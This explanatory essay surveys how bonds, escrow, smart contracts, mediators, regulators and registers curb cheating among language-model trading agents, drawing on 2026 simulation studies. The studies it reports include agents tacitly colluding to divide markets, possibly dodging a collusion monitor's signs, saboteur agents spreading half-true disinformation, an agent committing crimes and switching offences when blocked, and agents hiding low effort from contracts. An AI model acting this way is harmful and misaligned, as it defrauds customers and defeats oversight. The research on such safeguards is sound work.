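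Hiding prices may not work as well on language models. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices approached the monopoly level in some set-ups and fell to the competitive level in others. Some of the competitive set-ups showed agents both their rivals' prices and a summary of past prices. The paper suggests that this combination made it harder for the agents to coordinate on a high price.

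New competitors can also break up a cartel. Before 2012, France's three mobile operators had avoided selling cheap plans. When a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market, all three introduced low-cost brands to defend their share. In the simple model, adding a fourth seller raises the required δ only from 0.67 to 0.75, so Free Mobile probably had this effect mainly because it wasn't part of the existing understanding.

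Leniency programmes reward the first member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel whose other members paid €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose an automated version, in which the first agent to hand over its records escapes punishment and later ones get a smaller reduction. This could work on agents that have negotiated a price in private, but agents that merely match each other's prices would have nothing to confess.

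*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested public penalties that grew with repeated violations. Two language-model firms each decided how much of two products to make, and the total supply determined the prices. Such firms often divide the market without communicating, each leaving one product largely to the other. The researchers used six combinations of three models and 90 runs per set of rules.

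Nothing discouraged collusion under the first set of conditions. The second added a written ban to each firm's prompt. Under the third, a program watched the firms' output and enforced published penalties. A firm received a warning for its first violation and fines for further ones, which rose from 35% to 100% of the round's profit. After that, it could be excluded from the market for several rounds. Firms that returned to competing earned credits that reduced later fines.

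| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Escalating penalties | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and two GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more under it. The penalties worked in all six combinations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this with essentially the same condition as p × L > G, where G is now the extra profit from colluding. The threat alone was not enough, and the program issued 427 fines and intervened in 81 of the 90 runs.

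The way the researchers measured collusion also weakens the result. They judged how much remained by the same two signs the program looked for, which were firms that specialised in one product and products that one firm dominated. Firms could therefore have learned to avoid these signs while keeping prices high. Total profits did fall by 16%, but fines may account for some of that.

All of these penalties also require someone with the power to collect them. In a market without an arbiter, customers have to protect themselves, and one way is to buy less often and in larger amounts. A seller that wins a year's worth of orders by undercutting has a year before anyone can punish it. In the earlier example, moving from monthly to annual orders reduces the largest possible cartel from 114 sellers to ten. Small buyers could do this by pooling their orders, but also agreeing on a maximum price could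 be illegal.

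## Preventing cheating instead of punishing it

A seller that loses a $2 deposit if it cheats on a $1 sale has little reason to cheat, even if it will never meet the buyer again. Nobody has to trace the seller's owner, organise a boycott or take a loss to retaliate. Other mechanisms, such as holding both sides' goods until both have arrived, leave a cheat with nothing to gain.

### Bonds

Economists also call such a deposit a hostage. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) contrasts commitments that support exchange with threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over the other. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) retells an extreme example from Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can reassure the kidnapper by confessing to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him.

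If B is the value of the bond and p is the chance that somebody proves the cheating, the bond deters when

p × B > G.

This is the usual condition for a sanction, with the bond as the loss. In the book swap, the bond must therefore exceed 2 if half of all cheating is discovered. The continuation probability does not appear in this condition, so a bond works in one-off deals and in the last round of a long relationship. A cheat can't escape the loss by opening a new wallet, because it has already handed over the money. In Raub's basic model proof is certain, so a bond slightly larger than the gain from cheating is enough. He adds that a bond can compensate the victim, and that offering one can signal honesty, since a seller that plans to honor the deal expects to get it back.

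Mistakes make bonds expensive for honest traders. If honest traders lose their bonds a quarter of the time and cheats lose theirs half the time, the bond must exceed 4 to deter cheating. An honest trader then loses, on average, more than the 1 it gains from each swap. Paying forfeited bonds to the trader's partner would return the money to honest traders as a group, but would also reward false accusations. A sensible compromise is to give victims enough to cover their loss and the trouble of complaining, and send the rest elsewhere.

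A bond must also cover all of an agent's open deals. An agent with a $100 bond and a thousand open forty-cent deals can take $400 by cheating on all of them. Suppose a seller makes one forty-cent deal a minute, buyers have a week to complain, and half of all cheating is detected. The seller must then post a bond of about $8,000, twice its weekly sales. Established firms could afford this more easily than honest newcomers.

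*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that an agent's deposit could be computing time or prepaid use of AI models instead of money, which the agent would forfeit for breaking a contract. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard under which the customer's fee stays locked up until the work passes an evaluation, and an agent that will handle the customer's own money must first post collateral. Under this standard, the customer can also buy insurance against the agent's mistakes.

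### Escrow and self-executing contracts

In the book swap, escrow removes the gain from cheating. Both agents send their books to a third party, which releases them only when both have arrived. An agent that sends nothing keeps its own book, worth 1, and never gets its partner's. An agent that sends its book gets 2 if its partner does the same and gets its own book back if not, so sending is never worse than cheating.

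Someone must still check that the parcel contains the right book. Some payment systems have a third agent evaluate the work before the seller gets paid. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that a seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly own it, or flood the pool of candidates with its own evaluators. One remedy is for evaluators to post bonds too, though someone then has to judge the evaluators. A seller that delivers worthless work for $100 would pay a bribe of up to $100, so the evaluator's bond, multiplied by the chance of proving its dishonesty, has to exceed $100.

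A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it when certain conditions are met. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes it as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one. In its example, one agent hires another to do a computation and deposits the payment. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the program checks the proof and pays. This works well for a computation with a checkable answer, but is much less useful for a market forecast or a translation, whose quality no such proof can establish.

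In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models write contracts of this kind. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step, and each started with no chips in the other's main colour. They could promise to pay for each other's later steps. Without contracts, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

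When the agents could negotiate contracts that a program enforced, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at every move, sometimes made results worse. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with ordinary-language contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with program-enforced contracts. Neither type of contract usually covered every step the agents needed, but agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed only half as many further deals, apparently because they treated the contract as enough. The six models were fairly small or old, and most played each board only once.

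### A judge who cannot force anyone to pay

A market can also make reputation work better by giving traders a cheap way to check one another before they deal. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Milgrom, North and Weingast modelled a judge inspired by the medieval law merchant, a body of commercial rules that merchants are supposed to have developed and enforced among themselves. The judge has no police and cannot seize anything. Traders never meet the same partner twice, and know nothing about a new partner unless they ask the judge. Each deal goes through up to five steps:

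1. Each trader pays a small fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If either does, there is no honest trade.
2. The two traders deal, and each can perform or cheat.
3. A victim can pay to bring a case, but only if it asked about its partner beforehand.
4. The judge awards damages to a victim whose complaint is true.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records any refusal.

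A cheat pays the damages because it would otherwise lose all future trade. In the book swap, an honest deal gains each trader 1. If asking costs 0.1 and δ is 0.8, future trade is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so a cheat will pay damages of up to 3.6 to stay in business. Any amount up to that limit works if it is at least 1, to cancel the gain from cheating, and at least what it costs the victim to bring the case. A bond has no such upper limit, since the judge already holds the money.

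With suitable damages, honesty can last in this example if δ is at least 0.53, slightly more than the 0.50 that two permanent partners need. Spreading distrust without records, as in Kandori's model, required a δ of about 0.93 in a market of 1,000.

Traders keep the system running out of self-interest. They pay an enquiry fee to check their partners because they would otherwise lose the right to complain, and a partner that knew this would cheat them. If they are cheated, they complain because they expect compensation. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the enquiry fee is the only cost anyone pays.

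A dishonest judge might threaten to invent an unpaid judgment against any trader that doesn't pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist if they expect the judge to keep extorting anyone who has paid once. These traders refuse the first demand and skip that deal, so the judge loses its fee and gains nothing. Milgrom and colleagues found it harder to deter bribes from cheats who want to hide an unpaid judgment, and they left that problem unsolved.

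In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, the legal historian Emily Kadens calls the usual story behind the model a myth and argues that medieval merchants had little need for a specialised law. The logic of the model doesn't depend on the history, but the Middle Ages may offer little evidence that such a system works in practice.

Software agents could easily check a register of unpaid judgments, because a lookup takes milliseconds and returns a yes or no. But an agent with an unpaid judgment could escape the register by opening a new wallet, whereas traders in the model cannot change their names. A register would therefore also need bonds for newcomers or checks on who owns each agent.

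### Eight sets of rules for one market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several of these devices in one simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods. Each agent could produce only one of them. Producing a unit lowered an agent's payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. There was no money, and a fifth of all stock spoiled every round, so agents had to keep bartering. When one agent offered a trade, the other could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

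Each agent could trade with seven to nine neighbours and saw its full history with each of them. It could also send private messages to neighbours and public ones to everybody. It was told to maximise its own gain, with no loyalty to anyone.

The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. The researchers added programs that always cheated: four in round 51, four in round 101 and eight in round 151, by which time almost half of the traders were cheats. The table shows how much the average honest agent gained.

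| Rules | How they worked | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that agents hand to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Link-cutting | Agents drop bad neighbours and look for better ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can only talk and trade | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
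| Contracts | Agents can sign deals with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | Everybody sees each agent's record | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | Filing costs 1, the guilty pay 5 and the victim gets 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

At the start, the agents proposed designs for a mediator and voted on them. Using the mediator was free but took one extra action per trade. If both sides handed a trade to it, neither could cheat. The agents used it for 57.8% of trades, and honest agents did not cheat one another in the other trades either. Ng and Shen think that the option of mediation deterred cheating even when nobody used it. Another possible explanation is that agents skipped the mediator only with partners they already trusted.

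Gains in the market with communication only fell by 11% between the first and last 50 rounds, less than might be expected. This was probably because the agents could still remember who had cheated them and refuse to trade with those agents again.

Contracts had the highest score in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments but fell below the baseline here. One reason is that an agent had to propose terms, wait for a signature and then deliver, while two honest traders could simply swap. Agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 contracts and let another 725 expire, sometimes because they saw the penalty as a risk. They also broke 21.3% of the contracts that fell due. Agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication only.

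Trade volume cannot explain the whole ranking, though. Contracts produced 93% of the baseline's gains from 22% of its trades, so each trade was probably larger. Mediation also involved fewer trades than communication only, 8,330, yet ranked first.

Ng and Shen blame the poor result for costly sanctions on second-order free riding, in which each agent leaves the cost of punishment to others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a market where nobody punishes should do about as well as one where nobody can. Yet average gains were 129 lower with sanctions available in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived. Each unit spent on punishment destroys four, so punishment alone would account for the shortfall if every agent spent about 0.65 per round on it. The agents may have punished too much, or the threat of anonymous punishment may have made them wary of trading.

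The complaints court poses the same puzzle. It cost the average agent 112 over the first 50 rounds, which is hard to explain if, as the researchers say, the filing fee and the fine for invalid complaints discouraged agents from using it.

Each set of rules was run only once, so chance may account for some of these differences, especially the 7% gap between contracts and communication only. Mediation's 29% lead and the 43% shortfall under sanctions are more likely to be real, but every run used the same model, and the ranking might differ with another. The experiment also cannot show that the presence of cheats improves results under mediation. Gains under mediation rose as cheats arrived, but they might have risen even more without cheats as the agents gained experience, and no run tested this.

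### Disinformation against the mediator

A mediator protects a deal only after two agents have decided to make it. Ng and Shen tested this weak point by replacing the simple cheats with language-model saboteurs, whose instructions they rewrote five times to strengthen the attack.

The most damaging saboteurs mixed truth with claims nobody could check. They reminded an agent that a neighbour had honoured a real trade, then added that the neighbour was saving its best terms for somebody else. The agent could confirm the trade in the public records but not the motive. The saboteurs sent 1,099 such messages, along with 766 tempting offers meant to waste honest agents' time and goods.

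Honest agents' gains fell by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%. The market did not collapse, and their gains were still above the 1,209 in the market with communication only. However, the communication-only market had faced only the simple cheats, so the comparison doesn't show how much mediation helped against disinformation.

The 13.3% loss is also uncertain. The first and crudest set of saboteur instructions appeared to increase honest agents' gains by 14%. The researchers suggest that these saboteurs gave the others more chances to trade, but if single runs can vary that much by chance, the loss could also be due to chance. The drop in trade between honest agents is better evidence that the lies did some harm.

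### Refusing forbidden acts

Software can also block an offence before it happens, which stops even an agent that ignores fines, such as Anchor in CoordX World. In Study 1 of that project, Hyland-Wood and colleagues added a rule that checked every action before it took effect and rejected any use of the four crime tools. Over three runs, it blocked 87 attempts, 73 of them by Anchor, and no crimes took place. The rule did not depend on what Anchor wanted or whether it remembered being blocked.

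One of the three towns protected from crime still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. In other runs the rule allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one of these the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. A rule that forbids only the usual offence may therefore lead agents to commit a different one. Recording every action with a digital signature, without blocking any, had no clear effect.

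### When the keeper of the record cheats

In Study 1, the system that checked actions was honest. Study 4 dropped this assumption by dividing the ten agents among three organisations, one of which owned Anchor and ran the platform for everybody. In some runs, this host cheated. It let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from the log and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. The researchers scripted all of this, so the agents themselves did not decide to cheat.

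The alternative was a shared record with no host. Each organisation ran its own copy of the rules, and an action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it. The same condition applied to proving a crime, so no organisation could clear its own agents. Each arrangement had five runs.

| | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | none filed |
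| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | none filed |
| Shared record, one cheating organisation | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 genuine complaints against its agents. An honest host prevented crime as well as the shared record did, so the record helped only when the host was dishonest.

These outcomes largely follow from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. Only one organisation cheated, so there was always an honest one to contradict it. The script also didn't include the most obvious abuse of a shared record, which is blocking a competitor's legitimate business. Any organisation can do this if every other organisation must accept an action. Requiring only a majority would prevent this but would let two of the three organisations conspire.

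The honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation. The researchers had not designed this response, and had expected the victims to stop filing complaints that had no effect, or to retaliate. The result is worrying for the law merchant model, in which traders avoid a corrupt judge, who then loses business. But the agents' instructions assured them that reported crimes would be proven, complaining was free, and they could not move to another platform. An owner comparing platforms would have more choice than these agents did, but should not count on its agent to notice a corrupt one.

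### What contracts leave out

Prevention covers only conduct that somebody can describe in advance and check afterwards. A contract can require a weather dataset to have 10,000 rows and arrive by noon, but the seller can meet both conditions with careless measurements. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, using the economic theory of incomplete contracts.

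In the paper's example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can stop either from abandoning the project, but it cannot detect how hard they work, so both do the minimum. The paper's main theorem generalises this to any contract that cannot distinguish between some situations that call for different actions. If, in some of those situations, every rule the contract could contain leaves an agent with a reason to depart from the best joint outcome, self-interested agents will fall short of that outcome. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so it matters only as far as they hold in practice. They fail, for example, if the parties can verify the final result and attach large enough payments to it.

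In the experiments, five language models, including GPT-5.4, played a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the partner cooperates too. The models could negotiate a contract, which a program enforced. In one version, they also chose between high and low effort, which the contract could not detect.

When agents could hide their effort, the contracts mostly shifted cheating from visible actions to effort, which the contracts could not control. Self-interested agents cooperated visibly in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas and 98% of stag hunts, but scored about 40 and 32 on a scale where 100 is the best joint outcome. Agents instructed to maximise the group's total scored almost 100 in both games. The gap between the two kinds of agent was 60 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt, compared with 16 in both games without hidden effort.

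Agents can also write bad contracts when a good one is possible. In a fishing game where the best limit was easy to calculate, the models often set catch limits far too low. They renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient.

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents need to care about others' welfare. This is a reasonable aim for a team, but a difficult one for traders. A buyer's agent that maximises both owners' combined gain has no reason to haggle, because the price only moves money from one owner to the other. The researchers also warn that selfish agents can exploit agents that care about others, and that a single cheat can make cooperation collapse. They suggest letting agents inspect one another's code to verify their goals, but many owners would refuse to allow this.

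### Who pays for protection

Even cheap protection can seem like a poor deal to an individual trader. In the book swap, escrow saves an honest agent from losing 1 when its partner cheats. If 5% of partners are cheats, escrow is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.05 per swap, or 5% of the gain from an honest deal. But cheats may be rare because most traders use escrow. If everyone stops using it to save the fee, cheating becomes profitable again, much as it does when everyone leaves punishment to others. A marketplace can avoid this by making protection the default and keeping it as cheap and simple as Ng and Shen's mediator.

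Whoever sets that default becomes a partial arbiter. The mediator could guarantee trades because the simulation ran it and controlled everyone's goods. The contract penalties also relied on a system that could collect them. Outside a simulation, traders must choose the program, agree on its rules and give it control of their assets. That is easier than agreeing on a court, since the owners of two anonymous wallets can use the same escrow program without revealing their names or countries. The program can settle only the questions its programmers anticipated, such as whether a file arrived on time.

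For anything else, the traders still need someone to exercise judgement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends naming arbitrators and standards of evidence in advance, allowing a cancellation period for high-value deals, and having owners approve irreversible transactions themselves. All of this happens at human speed. An agent that closes a deal a minute can wait a day for its largest purchase of the month, but it has to rely on automatic protection for the other 43,000.
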